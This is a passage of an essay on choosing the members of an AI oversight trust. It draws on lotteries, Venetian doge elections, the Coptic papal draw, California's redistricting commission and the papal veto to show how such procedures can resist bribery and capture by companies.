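The last person to reveal a number can work out who will win before anyone else does. If they dislike the result, they can claim to have lost their number and hope for a new draw. The final input should therefore be something nobody can withhold, such as dice thrown in front of witnesses or the result of a national lottery on a date announced in advance.

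A public random beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals, does the same job. The one developed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a number every minute. The organisers name a future minute and use the number published then, but they have to trust whoever runs the beacon. Some beacons, such as drand, reduce this problem by splitting the work among many organisations, so that a few dishonest ones can't predict or choose the result.

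Finally, the organisers publish the program that turns the random number into a list of winners. Anyone can run it on their own computer and check the list, so nobody has to trust the organisers' machine. The program has to be public before the random number exists, or the organisers could write several versions and pick the one whose result they liked.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, already uses a similar method to draw the voting members of the committee that nominates its leaders. It publishes a numbered list of volunteers, a formula, and the future events, such as lottery results, that will supply the formula's random input. The volunteers are mostly engineers, who can check the calculation themselves. For a wider audience, it is sensible to add physical dice, even if the mathematics doesn't need them.

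### Drawing an assembly when most people decline

Organisers of citizens' assemblies and oversight juries write to a random sample of the population, but many people decline, and those who accept differ from those who don't. A simple draw from the volunteers might produce an assembly with far too many graduates. Organisers therefore set quotas for traits such as age, sex, education and region, and a computer picks a panel that meets all of them.

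Quotas make some people much more likely to win than others. If 200 people volunteer for 40 places, their average chance is 20%. But if at least four places must go to people who left school without qualifications, and only five volunteers did, those five have an average chance of at least 80%. A sixth volunteer who lied about leaving school without qualifications would raise their own chance to about 67%.

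Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain how the choice of algorithm can make this worse. Leximin makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, but earlier work by Flanigan and others found that a volunteer who guesses which characteristics the algorithm needs can sometimes guarantee a place by claiming to have them. Minimax instead makes the highest chance as low as possible, which gives liars the least to gain but often leaves many honest volunteers with no chance.

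Goldilocks is a compromise that penalises both very high and very low chances of selection. Its main version adds the highest chance divided by the average to the average divided by the lowest, and minimises the total. If everyone had the same chance, the total would be 2. With an average of 20%, a maximum of 40% and a minimum of 10%, it would be 4. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks came close to Leximin on the lowest chance and to Minimax on the highest. When no type of volunteer is rare, the amount a group of liars can gain grows only with the square root of their number, and shrinks as the pool grows.

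Organisers can also let the public check such a draw. A computer prepares a numbered list of panels, usually 1,000, that all meet the quotas. The organisers publish the list without names, then draw one number live to choose the panel. A volunteer who appears on 200 of the 1,000 panels can see that they had a 20% chance of being selected.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, object that algorithms of this family spread the probability over only a few of the possible panels. Two volunteers might almost always be picked together, or almost never. Many different lotteries also give each person the same individual chance, so the outcome depends on technical details that nobody has had to justify. Their alternative gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. In principle, one could draw people at random, check the quotas and start again until a panel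 passes. With twenty or thirty quotas that would take far too long, so their program gets the same result faster by counting the possible panels. It worked for all but eight of 86 real assembly lotteries.

This method leaves organisers no discretion once they have set the quotas. It also makes the winners as hard to predict as the quotas allow, so they are harder to bribe in advance. But in its basic form, it doesn't equalise people's chances as well as Leximin does. That seems a reasonable sacrifice for a jury that checks stewards for favouritism, because preventing anyone from steering the choice matters more than giving each volunteer the same odds.

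### Drawing from a small pool of AI specialists

A nine-member AI body needs hardly any of this machinery. It has few quotas, and separate lists for technical and other seats can handle most of them. Suppose all nine members were drawn from 78 people, three from each of 26 employers, and no two could share an employer. About a third of random draws would meet this rule. The organisers could repeat the draw by computer until one passed, which would give every permitted group the same chance, as de Azevedo and Gölz recommend. The published program would have to do the repeating, so that nobody could choose when to stop.

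Specialists also can't lie about themselves as easily as anonymous volunteers can, provided the quotas use facts that others can check, such as a current employer or a main source of funding. A quota for critics of the AI industry would be a mistake, because some candidates would pretend to have doubts about the industry in order to qualify.

The main danger is that the pool becomes too small for a random draw to protect against corruption. If three technical seats are drawn from 78 people and a company has the support of 26 of them, there is about a 26% chance that its supporters will fill at least two of the seats. In the pessimistic estimate, only seven people qualify, and a company could court them all. The Athenian demes had a similar problem, and the solution in both cases is to enlarge the pool before the draw. A rule might require at least ten names for each technical seat, although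 the exact number is a matter of judgement.

A small pool also makes refusals dangerous. If everyone knows who would replace a winner who declines, a company can offer the winner an attractive job elsewhere to get the replacement it prefers. The organisers should therefore draw a complete order of replacements at the start, identify people only by number, and reveal a person's name only when that person is next in line for an open seat. Each candidate would know only their own number and could check that it was in the draw. An auditor with no part in running the draw would have to confirm that every number belonged to one real, qualified person, and that nobody had sold the key matching numbers to names.

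## Alternating lots and votes

Voters can pick the best candidate, which a lottery can't, but anyone who wants to bribe the voters can find out who they are. From 1268 to 1797, the Republic of Venice alternated between the two methods within each election of its doge. Lots repeatedly cut a group of electors down to about a dozen, and each small group then voted in a larger one. Only the last group, of 41 men, voted on the doge.

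The Venetians took almost a century to develop this procedure. After a doge was murdered in 1172, they moved the vote from a popular assembly to eleven electors, according to Molinari's *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (2019). From 1178, four men picked forty electors, each of whom needed the approval of three of the four. In 1229 the forty split evenly, so the Venetians settled that election by lot and then added a forty-first elector. They began alternating lots and votes in 1268.

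### The ten rounds

| Round | Method | Number chosen | Approvals each needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot among the Great Council | 30 | – |
| 2 | Lot among the 30 | 9 | – |
| 3 | Vote by the 9 | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot among the 40 | 12 | – |
| 5 | Vote by the 12 | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot among the 25 | 9 | – |
| 7 | Vote by the 9 | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot among the 45 | 11 | – |
| 9 | Vote by the 11 | 41 | 9 of 11 |
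| 10 | Vote by the 41 | 1 (the doge) | 25 of 41 |

Only council members aged 30 or over could take part. No family could have two members in the same group, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him. A large family therefore gained little from its size, and anyone who wanted to control the later groups needed allies in dozens of families.

The electors used approval voting, in which each man voted yes or no on every name and could approve as many as he liked. Any name that received the required number of approvals was accepted, and if too few were accepted, the group voted again. This system lets people support a candidate who is unlikely to win without wasting their vote, but only if they vote on all the names at the same time. In 1268 the electors took the names one by one, so a man might reject an acceptable candidate because he hoped for a better one later. Venice eventually fixed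 this, but historians have not established when.

Mowbray and Gollmann noticed that in every round except the last, the threshold is three quarters of the group, rounded up. With groups of these sizes, even four smaller factions acting together could not outvote the largest one. The 25 votes needed in the last round may have been meant to stop Venice's 24 traditional founding families from choosing a doge alone, since each family could have only one elector.

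The process was faster than one might expect. Molinari reports that the first nine rounds took three days on average. The last round could take only a few hours, though in 1618 it took thirty days to elect Nicolò Donà.

### What a buyer could gain

Mowbray and Gollmann worked out how well the ten rounds would have resisted bribery. They assume the council has two factions, each with its own candidate, and that nobody changes sides between rounds. A bribe turns a voter into a member of the buyer's faction. A faction with enough men in a group to meet the threshold fills the next group with as many of its own people as it can. If neither faction has enough, they bargain, and the next group reflects their strengths in the current one. In the model, a bare majority of the 41 can choose the doge. Mowbray and Gollmann leave out the family rule because there were no figures on family size.

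Under these assumptions, nearly everything depends on the nine men left after the second round, who cast the first votes. A faction with seven of them can choose all forty members of the next group and is then certain to win. A faction with two or fewer has no chance, because the other side has at least seven. In between, the result depends on luck in the later draws. For a buyer who has corrupted a share q of a large electorate, the chance of winning is

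P(q) = the sum, for i from 0 to 9, of a(i) × C(9, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(9 − i)

Here i is the number of corrupted men among the nine, and C(9, i) is the number of ways to pick i men from nine. Everything after a(i) is the chance of drawing exactly i corrupted men, and a(i) is the buyer's chance of winning from that point. The value of a(i) is 0 for two or fewer corrupted men, about 0.196 for three, 0.393 for four, 0.607 for five and 0.805 for six, and 1 for seven or more.

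If the buyer has corrupted 20% of the council, the chance of drawing exactly three of his men is 17.6%. Multiplying that by 0.196 gives 3.4%, and the other cases bring the total to 7.3%. The table compares this with two simpler methods, a majority vote of the whole council and a lottery in which everyone writes down a name and one slip drawn from an urn decides.

| Share of voters corrupted | Majority vote | One slip from an urn | Venetian procedure |
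|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 19% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 33% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 93% |

So the Venetians gave up complete protection against a buyer with fewer than half the votes. In return, a buyer with more than half could no longer be sure of winning. On these numbers alone the trade looks poor, since a buyer is far more likely to be able to secretly bribe 20% of an electorate than 60%.

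But majority voting looks this safe partly because the model has only two candidates. In an election with five candidates, where whoever gets the most votes wins, 30% of the votes could easily be enough to win.

The trade is also better for a board than for a doge, because a trust can tolerate one bad member more easily than Venice could tolerate a bad doge. Suppose a nine-member trust ran the Venetian procedure separately for each seat, and a company had corrupted 30% of the voters. The company would have a 19% chance of winning any given seat, but only about a 1.4% chance of winning a majority of five or more. If it had corrupted 40% of the voters, its chance of winning a majority would be about 15%.

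All these figures describe bribery before the draw. If the model is right, once the nine men were known, a buyer with at least 43 supporters from different families could guarantee the result by winning over just seven of them. Those seven would have filled the next group with his supporters, so the later rounds would not have stopped him. The ten rounds therefore gave less protection than they seem to, and much depended on keeping outsiders away from the electors while they worked.

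### Protection for minorities, honest or bought

Molinari studies a simpler procedure, in which electors drawn by lot choose between two candidates by supermajority, a required share of votes above one half. She assumes that if neither side reaches that share, the two sides bargain, and each side's chance of getting its way equals its share of the electors. She finds that a minority faction has some chance of winning unless it is tiny, but that this chance never exceeds its share of the whole assembly.

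Raising the threshold for election brings the minority's chance of winning closer to its share of the assembly. Suppose a faction holds 30% of a large assembly that picks nine electors by lot. By Molinari's formula, the faction wins about 10% of the time with a threshold of five votes and about 22% of the time with a threshold of seven. Having fewer electors helps a very small minority, but for larger minorities the effect depends on the threshold.

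Molinari presents this as protection for minorities, but the formula protects a bribed minority as much as an honest one. A high threshold helps any faction with less than half the votes, because the faction can refuse to agree until it gets something in return.

Molinari also points out that a supermajority rule can make a single bribe very valuable. If 100 people vote directly and a candidate needs 80 votes, a faction of 20 can block every candidate by bribing one more person. Choosing the electors by lot reduces this problem, because one more supporter only slightly changes the faction's odds of having enough electors to block a candidate.

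A Venetian minority was often able to bargain. In Mowbray and Gollmann's model, a faction with 138 of the council's 480 members (29%) was more likely than not to have enough of the nine electors to block the other side. The majority would then have had to offer the minority something, even if the majority's candidate won.

The procedure also rewarded broad factions. Suppose a new doge divides a fixed reward equally among the other members of his faction. Under majority voting, each member's expected reward is highest when the faction is just over half the council, because extra members take a share without raising the chance of winning. Under the Venetian rules, a faction of that size, 241 men, wins only about half the time, so its members gain by recruiting more. The expected reward per member peaks at 357 men, about three quarters of the council, when the faction wins about 87% of the time.

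This property is attractive in a city afraid of civil war, but less obviously so for AI oversight, where people from several developers might form a three-quarters coalition to share out the seats.

Mowbray and Gollmann also tried a version with many candidates. They gave each of the 480 oligarchs a random list of ten favourites and ran the election 10,000 times. Although the candidates differed only slightly in popularity at the start, one of them won between 2,000 and 2,500 of the elections. They found the same pattern with two other sets of lists. The procedure may therefore have helped a divided council settle on someone with slightly wider support than the rest.

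They found little reason for so many different group sizes. Their simplified version has seven rounds and uses only two sizes. Nine people are picked by lot and elect 45, each of whom needs approval from seven of the nine. This happens three times, and the last 45 then elect the leader. Whatever a faction's size, its chance of winning differs from its chance under the original procedure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

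### How Venetians got round the rules

In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an outsider, received 17 approvals from the 41 electors in the ninth ballot of the last round. In the tenth he received 26, one more than he needed. Some people claimed that his supporters had voted in the earlier ballots for a man nobody wanted, which enticed other electors into voting for Foscari. According to this account, his supporters then all switched to him at the same time.

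The previous doge, Tommaso Mocenigo, had warned on his deathbed that Foscari would drag the republic into ruinous wars, according to WEHD's *Francesco Foscari*, an old encyclopedia entry. Foscari soon went to war with Milan, and the fighting continued on and off for much of his 34-year reign, the longest of any doge.

Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that the trick worked because the electors still voted on one name at a time, and speculate that the favourite, Pietro Loredan, might otherwise have won. Voting on all the names together would have made the trick harder but probably not impossible, since Foscari's supporters are said to have misled the others over several ballots. Keeping the totals secret until someone had won would have helped more.

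Open vote-selling was common in the Great Council. Around 1500 the diarist Marin Sanudo described poor nobles nicknamed the "Switzers" because they sold their votes as readily as Swiss mercenaries sold their services. Their leaders tipped their hats to show whom to support and tugged their beards to show whom to reject. This account comes from Robert Finlay's study of the city, discussed in the London Review of Books' *Politics in Renaissance Venice*. Great men also courted poorer ones every day in the square outside St Mark's. Vote-selling lasted, and History Walks Venice describes impoverished nobles called barnabotti who lived by begging or selling their votes.

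These votes were mostly for ordinary offices, and the lots made them much less useful in choosing a doge. With about 2,000 men on the council, a Switzer had roughly a half per cent chance of being among the first nine electors. If someone bought a hundred Switzers, on average fewer than one would be in that group.

A richer candidate might have waited to offer bribes until the final group of electors was known. Paolo Renier won 40 of the 41 votes on the first ballot in 1779, and according to Italy On This Day, people widely believed that he had bought the election with money he made in Constantinople. This is only a rumour, and such a lopsided vote could also mean that the electors agreed on him. Molinari thinks that serious scandals over the doge's election were rare and happened mainly in the republic's declining years.

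Rival blocs survived even within the council, which had been closed to most outsiders since 1297. The old and newer noble houses fought over the office of doge for generations, and the old houses also worked together to win other posts.

### Whether the procedure kept Venice stable

The republic outlasted almost all its Italian rivals, and Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, partly credit the way it chose its leader. They show that 25 votes out of 41 matches a formula from modern voting theory. If voters' preferences are similar enough, requiring a majority of this size produces a single winner and rules out cycles in which voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But the result assumes a fair amount of agreement among the voters, and that agreement is a large part of what needs explaining.

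The Cato Institute argues that the early electors had little reason to scheme, because they could not predict how their choices would affect the outcome. That seems wrong for an organised faction. In Mowbray and Gollmann's model, seven of the first nine men could guarantee the result by choosing members of their own faction.

Doges were less likely to come from their predecessor's family after 1268, but mostly because of an earlier reform. Of the 43 doges before 1268, seven came from the same family as their predecessor, and in six of those cases a son followed his father. Of the 75 later ones, only two did, and both followed a brother. But Venice had stopped doges from appointing a co-ruler, in effect an heir, in the middle of the eleventh century, and no doge came from his predecessor's family between then and 1268.

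Doges also served for less time after 1268, an average of 6.9 years instead of 11.4, because the electors preferred old men. Between 1400 and 1600 the average doge was 72 when he took office. In 1618 a candidate whom people considered too young at 63 walked with a stoop in the weeks before the election, apparently to look older. The shorter terms may have made losing an election easier to bear, since a defeated faction would soon have another chance.

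Molinari's comparison with Genoa is a reason for caution. Genoa was also a trading republic run by noble families, but its families belonged to rigid clans that struggled to cooperate, and more than once the city had to bring in an outside power to keep order. Molinari warns that a rule requiring broad agreement can cause serious strife in such a place, because each side can block the other indefinitely. No election of a Venetian doge ever stalled, which suggests that Venice's nobles were already willing to compromise.

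The procedure could still have strengthened that habit. Mowbray and Gollmann think its length and complexity were useful partly as theatre. Over several days, the nobles showed one another that they took the choice seriously and would accept the result. The laws limiting the doge's power also made losing less dangerous.

The procedure probably helped stop any one family from taking over, but nobody can separate its effect from those of a closed elite, old doges and a weak office. The comparison of Basel with Zurich is better evidence. Some of the Venetian claims could still be tested, because the Rulers of Venice database includes the doges' electors from 1329 to 1523. A historian could use it to check how often one bloc dominated the groups that chose the doge.

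### Voting first and drawing last

Venice drew lots to decide who would vote, whereas Egypt's Coptic Orthodox Church votes first and then picks the winner by lot from the three candidates with the most votes. The church's 1957 rules require this procedure, which it used to choose popes in 1959, 1971 and 2012.

In 2012 the Coptic church cut 17 candidates to five, and each elector could vote for three of them. *Final Three Papal Candidates Announced for Altar Lot* (Coptic Orthodox Diocese of Los Angeles, 2012) reports that 2,256 of 2,417 electors voted. Bishop Raphael received 1,980 votes, Bishop Tawadros 1,623 and Father Raphael Ava Mina 1,530. The other two received 680 and 305. On 4 November a blindfolded boy drew one of the top three names at the altar of the cathedral in Cairo, and Tawadros became pope.

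The most popular candidate lost, but all three had the support of at least two thirds of those who voted. Youssef Sidhom, the editor of the Coptic newspaper Watani, told Christianity Today that everyone "breathed a sigh of relief" at the final three and that there was no real preference between them. A draw does little harm when most voters accept every candidate in it. A rule that always takes the top three doesn't guarantee that acceptance, since most voters could dislike the third candidate.

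Ibrahim (2015), in *Clerical Democracy*, objects that the draw undermines the vote, because even an overwhelming majority no longer guarantees victory. He also notes that the 1957 rules cut the electorate from several thousand to 662, and that bishops selected most of the lay members. The second complaint seems more serious for preventing capture, because the draw can't correct for a packed electorate.

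An organised majority could also defeat the Coptic method without packing anything. If 51% of the electors agree on the same three candidates, those candidates will take all three places in the draw. The church's bishops approved new rules in 2014 that keep the draw and give more priests and lay people a vote. A larger electorate is harder to organise, but a majority that managed it could still fill all three places.

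Coptic believers accept the result because they see it as God's choice, but an AI trust would have to rely on a draw that anyone can check.

### A shorter version for an AI trust

Running all ten rounds would be possible today. Equality by Lot's *Venice and Why Sortition is Not Enough* (2018) reports that the Austrian political party G!LT wrote the Venetian model into its statutes for choosing its leaders, partly because people who know a candidate personally are harder to impress with showmanship. But an AI trust has little reason to summon forty people several times to fill one seat. Even the seven-round version needs groups of 45, more than half of the 78 possible trustees in the earlier middle estimate.

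A trust could instead draw lots both before and after the vote. For each vacancy it would draw nine electors from a pool of several hundred people without ties to any developer, and no two could share an employer or a main funder. The electors would vote yes or no on every candidate who had passed the test, all at once and in secret. The three names with the most approvals would go into a draw, provided each had at least seven.

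The electors don't all need to be AI specialists, because the candidates have already shown on the test that they can do the job. Retired judges, auditors and scientists in other fields could assess whether someone is careful and independent. The pool of electors can therefore be much larger than the pool of trustees. To corrupt 30% of 500 electors, a company would have to win over 150 people, any of whom could report the attempt.

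Requiring seven approvals fixes the weakness in the Coptic method, since five of the nine electors could no longer fill the shortlist by themselves. But three electors could then block every name, so the rules need a way to resolve a deadlock. The sides could divide the shortlist in proportion to their numbers, so that a side with a third of the electors names one of the three candidates. Or the organisers could replace all nine electors with newly drawn ones, repeating this until a group fills the shortlist. The table gives a buyer's chance of winning the seat under each rule, assuming that electors always vote with their own side.

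| Share of the pool corrupted | Venetian procedure | Nine electors who share out the places | Nine electors, replaced if they can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 7% | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 19% | 22% | 1% |
| 40% | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| 60% | 67% | 64% | 90% |

Sharing out the places gives results close to the Venetian ones with far fewer steps. Replacing the electors resists a small buyer much better but a very large one much worse, so it suits a big outside pool, where secretly corrupting more than half the members would be very difficult. If the pool were only twenty or thirty people, sharing out the places would be safer.

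Replacing the electors has two drawbacks. If 30% of the pool is corrupt, the organisers would need about two draws on average, and at 40% about four, so a company that benefits from delay could gain by keeping a seat empty. The rule also disadvantages honest minorities. If 30% of the electors were much more worried about catastrophic risks than the rest, they would almost never get their own candidate approved, although they could often block one they considered reckless. Both effects should be weaker in practice, because honest people will sometimes approve a candidate from the other side.

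Some computer scientists hope that lots also make it harder to vote tactically. *Lot-based Voting Rules* (Walsh and Xia, 2012) studies procedures that draw some of the voters by lot and count only their votes. It shows that calculating a candidate's chance of winning, which a tactical voter would need to do, can be too hard even for a computer. But this applies mostly when there are many candidates or when some votes count for more than others. With ten candidates and nine equal electors, a company could easily estimate the odds, so the trust should keep the totals secret between ballots to avoid a repeat of 1423.

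## Letting rival interests strike names

The procedures described so far try to keep interested parties away from the choice, but California gives them a small part in it. When the state picks the citizens who redraw its electoral districts, party leaders may each strike some finalists without giving a reason, but they can't add anyone. If rivals have equal numbers of strikes, each can remove the people it trusts least, and both should be able to accept whoever is left. But a side that has the only strikes can shape the list in its own favour.

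### How California picks its redistricting commission

California's legislators used to draw the districts in which they and the state's members of Congress ran for election. Voters gave the job to a Citizens Redistricting Commission through ballot measures in 2008 and 2010. It has five Democrats, five Republicans and four members from neither party. Common Cause's *California Redistricting Law* (2019) sets out the selection, which happens every ten years:

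1. Voters with a steady party registration and a recent voting record may apply. The State Auditor removes anyone with political ties, such as people who in the past ten years have run for state or federal office, worked for a party, lobbied, or given a candidate $2,000 or more in a year.
2. The Auditor draws three experienced state auditors by lot, one from each main party and one from neither. They choose 60 finalists, 20 from each political group, and may not discuss the applicants with legislators.
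3. Four legislative leaders, a Democrat and a Republican from each chamber, may each strike two people from each group, or 24 in all.
4. The Auditor draws eight members by lot from the remaining names: three Democrats, three Republicans and two others.
5. Those eight choose six more, two from each group, so that the commission reflects the state's diversity. The choice needs the support of at least two Democrats, two Republicans and one other member.

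The California Citizens Redistricting Commission (2023) reports that the first round, in 2010, attracted over 30,000 initial applicants and the second, in 2020, attracted 20,724. Most never finished the longer second application. PPIC, a California research institute, reported that almost 5,000 people were willing to fill it out in the first round. Only 2,003 did in 2020, according to Casellas, Minta and Grose in *The California Citizens Redistricting Commission*.

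The people chosen this way managed to work together. The first commission approved its congressional map by 12 votes to 2 and won all four lawsuits against its maps. The second approved everything unanimously, and nobody sued over the result. The strikes don't fully explain this, because a map also needs three votes from each political group, which forces the members to compromise.

### What the strikes did in 2020

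The leaders used all 24 strikes in 2020 and removed seven of the 14 Latino finalists. No other ethnic group lost half its finalists. None of the first eight members drawn was Latino, although Latinos make up almost 40% of the state's population. Casellas, Minta and Grose argue that this outcome would have been extremely unlikely if the leaders had not struck so many Latinos.

That is true compared with the leaders striking other people instead. Compared with no strikes at all, the effect was small, because the leaders also removed 17 people from other groups. Latinos made up 23% of the finalists before the strikes and 20% afterwards. The commission, which counts 13 Latino finalists, puts the chance of drawing none of them into the first eight at 9.7%. If the 13 had been split seven, three and three among the political groups, which fits the commission's description, the chance without any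 strikes would have been about 11%. So the result was mostly bad luck, and the eight corrected it in the last step by giving four of the six remaining seats to Latinos.

The secrecy is harder to defend. The leaders published one joint list without saying who had struck whom or why. A state regulation, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 2 § 60852* (2009), bars struck applicants from appealing. Grose (2023), in *Fair Maps in the State of California*, wants each leader to disclose the names they struck and their reasons. The same study reports that the main argument for keeping strikes is that the leaders research the finalists closely and may catch someone the auditors missed. Casellas and colleagues would consider dropping strikes.

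A strike that requires a good reason is a different power from one that requires none, and American trial courts treat the two separately. Lawyers can ask the judge to remove any number of jurors for bias, and each side can also remove a few without explanation. Since 1986, lawyers whose strikes appear to target jurors of one race have had to give a race-neutral reason. England abolished strikes without explanation in 1988.

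### Michigan's lighter version

Michigan's voters created a similar commission in 2018, with 13 members. The secretary of state draws 200 semi-finalists by lot from everyone who qualifies, rather than having a panel look for the best applicants, and weights the draw so that the group resembles the state's population. Four legislative leaders may each strike five names. A second draw then fills all 13 seats, so no member chooses a colleague.

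Michigan's leaders can therefore remove at most 10% of the names, while California's can remove 40%. This gives Michigan's leaders much less influence over who serves, but nobody has checked whether the state's remaining candidates would be good at the job. An AI body with technical seats needs that check, but it could still copy Michigan's ratio of strikes to names.

### How politicians got round the commission

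The strikes and the draw determined who sat on California's commission, but in 2011 the state's Democratic members of Congress set out to influence what the commissioners heard. ProPublica's *How Democrats Fooled California's Redistricting Commission*, published that December, reconstructed the effort from internal emails and memos.

The commission had promised to keep "communities of interest" together and relied on residents to describe them. Democrats worked out which districts would help them, then recruited people to testify for matching communities without mentioning the party. One group, OneSanJoaquin, was little more than a Facebook page with maps and ready-made testimony for keeping San Joaquin County in a single district. Voting-rights law meant that such a district would have to include Democratic areas nearer San Francisco, although keeping the county together sounded like a Republican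 cause. A consultant working for Jerry McNerney, a Democratic congressman, had drawn the maps, and more than a dozen people delivered the testimony. McNerney had won by one point in 2010, and the party calculated that he would have won by seven in his new district.

The commissioners had made this easier by agreeing not to look at party data. The rule kept them from favouring a party, but it also meant they couldn't see when a map proposed by someone else favoured one. They had about 30,000 pieces of testimony and no good way to organise them. Commissioner Stanley Forbes said they knew some witnesses would be "political shills" and did their best to spot them.

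ProPublica's evidence is stronger for the deception than for its effect. A party projection showed a gain of six or seven seats, when most people had predicted one or two at most. But the old map had protected incumbents, so almost any new map might have moved seats. California Common Cause, which supported the commission, replied that the new map displaced incumbents from both parties and put two Democrats, Howard Berman and Brad Sherman, in the same district. A Los Angeles Times editorial (2011) found little evidence that the tactics had made the process illegitimate.

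An AI trust could face the same tactic whenever it asks outside experts about a release. It should require everyone who gives evidence to disclose who pays them. If it hides some information from its members to keep them impartial, a separate auditor should see that information and check whether the decisions keep favouring the same people.

In 2025 politicians openly set aside the commission's congressional map. After Texas redrew its own districts to help Republicans, California's legislature passed a new map in August, and about 64% of voters approved it in November as Proposition 50. The California Secretary of State's *Official Title and Summary* says the map applies through 2030 and the commission takes over again in 2031. *How Proposition 50 succeeded while Republican gerrymandering failed* (Gotta, 2026) reports that the new map produced gains for Democrats in the 2026 elections. Walters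 (2026), in *California's congressional gerrymander worked. What happens after the next census?*, expects Democrats to want favourable maps after the next census too.

Democrats and Republicans could strike equal numbers of candidates for the commission, but Democrats controlled the legislature that wrote the replacement map. The equal strikes did not stop one party from asking voters to take the mapmaking away from the commission.

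### The crowns' veto over popes

From the seventeenth century, the rulers of France, Spain and Austria each claimed a right to exclude a candidate for pope. By custom, each ruler could veto one candidate per election by having a cardinal announce it to the others.

Austria was the last to use the veto, in August 1903. Cardinal Jan Puzyna of Kraków announced that Emperor Franz Joseph objected to Mariano Rampolla, the previous pope's secretary of state, whom Austria considered too friendly to France. Rampolla had led the voting with 29 of 62 votes but needed 42. The cardinals protested, and he gained a vote later that day, but two days after the veto they elected Giuseppe Sarto, who became Pius X. Sarto might have won without the veto, since Rampolla was so far short. In January 1904 the new pope banned the veto and threatened anyone who delivered one with excommunication.

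The crowns' veto was much more dangerous than California's strikes, even though the three rival crowns had only one veto each and California's four leaders have six strikes each. It was more dangerous because of when a crown could use it and how many seats were being filled.

| | California | Michigan | Papal elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could remove names | Four party leaders | Four party leaders | Three Catholic monarchs |
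| Names each could remove | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Size of the pool | 60 | 200 | In practice, a few leading cardinals |
| Seats to fill | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Timing | Before the draw | Before the draw | During the voting |

A crown could wait until the ballots showed who was winning and then remove him, but a Californian leader has to strike names before anyone knows who will be drawn. Only five of the twelve people left in each main party's group serve, so the person struck probably wouldn't have served, and if they had, they would have held only one of fourteen seats.

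### When strikes are safe

Strikes are safest when rivals get equal numbers of them, can remove only a small part of the pool, and must use them at the same time, before the draw.

Strikes have much more effect after the draw than before it. In the earlier example of nine people drawn from 78, of whom 26 favour the company, the company gets three friendly stewards on average. If it can strike three names before the draw, the average rises to 3.12. If it instead waits until after the draw, strikes three winners who don't favour it and has random replacements drawn, the average rises to about four, a gain roughly eight times as large.

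If the parties strike names at the same time, none can adjust its choices after seeing another's. California's law sets a deadline and calls for a joint list, but doesn't stop the leaders from negotiating. An AI body could have each party publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list, as in the checkable draw described earlier, and then reveal all the lists together. Two parties would sometimes strike the same person, which does no harm because it leaves more names in the pool.

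Anthropic can hold up the trust's choice for one board seat. This power is closer to the crowns' veto, because the company can use it after learning who was chosen, although its employees then vote on the matter.

### Who should hold strikes over AI stewards

The company has a reasonable claim to a few strikes. It may know something damaging about a candidate that it can't prove, and a steward whom the managers refuse to talk to will learn very little. Investors and staff could make similar claims, but they and the managers usually all own shares, so giving each group its own strikes would give one financial interest three sets. The three groups should share a single allowance. Staff who know of a problem with a candidate can still report it as evidence for a body independent of the company to judge. These objections need no limit, because they have to be supported.

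A government has a legitimate interest in who oversees a powerful technology, but the party in power might strike critics of its own policies. It gains less by doing so if the main opposition party gets the same number of strikes, as in California. Foreign governments are affected too, but giving strikes to dozens of them would empty the pool, so those governments would have to submit evidence instead.

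Civil society is the hardest to represent because nobody can speak for all of it, and some of its organisations depend on money from AI developers. A lottery among consumer groups, unions and professional associations that take no such money could decide which of them uses civil society's strikes.

The four holders would then be the company's side, the governing party, the opposition and civil society. With three strikes each, they could remove at most 12 of the 78 candidates, or 15%. If the company held all 12 strikes and used them on people outside its camp, its chance of a majority would rise from the 13% calculated earlier to 24%. If it held three and the other holders used all nine of theirs on its supporters, the chance would drop to about 4%. The 4% figure is optimistic because the other holders would have to recognise the company's supporters and want to remove them.

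The technical list needs extra protection from strikes. If three technical seats require at least ten names each, as suggested earlier, 30 names must remain, so only six could be struck from a list of 36. California similarly guarantees that at least twelve names remain in each political group.

### When everyone strikes the independent-minded

Rivals sometimes want the same thing. A company and a government that both want a system released quickly may each fear a stubborn auditor more than they fear the other's friends. The auditor also has no party to retaliate if their name is struck.

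California's rules are weak here. The Democratic and Republican leaders can together remove eight of the 20 finalists who belong to neither party, and nobody from that group can strike anyone. Each leader's strikes are divided equally among the three groups, so a leader can't save the ones meant for the unaffiliated and use them on a rival party's members.

Suppose the 78 candidates consist of 26 who favour the company, 26 who favour its critics and 26 independents who favour neither. If all 12 strikes fall on the independents, their expected number of seats drops from three to just under two. If the holders could strike 40% of the names, as in California, they could remove 31 people, enough to eliminate every independent. This risk is the best reason to keep the allowance small, since a party with only three strikes will probably use them on its clearest opponents.

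Sealed lists also make collusion riskier, because neither side can check that the other has kept a bargain until both have used their strikes. A rule that restored anyone struck by two opposing sides, on the theory that such a person must be independent, could be abused. The company could protect an obvious friend by striking that friend itself, expecting its critics to do the same.

The organisers should publish who struck whom once the draw is over. After several rounds, this would show whether a company always removes people who have criticised it. A researcher who hopes to become a steward might still avoid criticising the company in public, for fear of being struck. A small allowance of strikes would also reduce this fear, since a company with three strikes can't remove fifty critics.

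## Shutting electors off from outside pressure

A company that has used up its strikes can still try to bribe or pressure the electors. In the nine-elector design described earlier, seven electors can put any name on the shortlist and three can block every name, so a bribe is most effective between the draw and the vote. The Roman Catholic Church has worked on this problem for centuries. Its cardinals elect the pope in a conclave (from the Latin for "with a key"), cut off from the outside world until one man has two thirds of the votes. The Church adopted most of the main rules in response to elections that had gone wrong.

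### From two popes to a locked room

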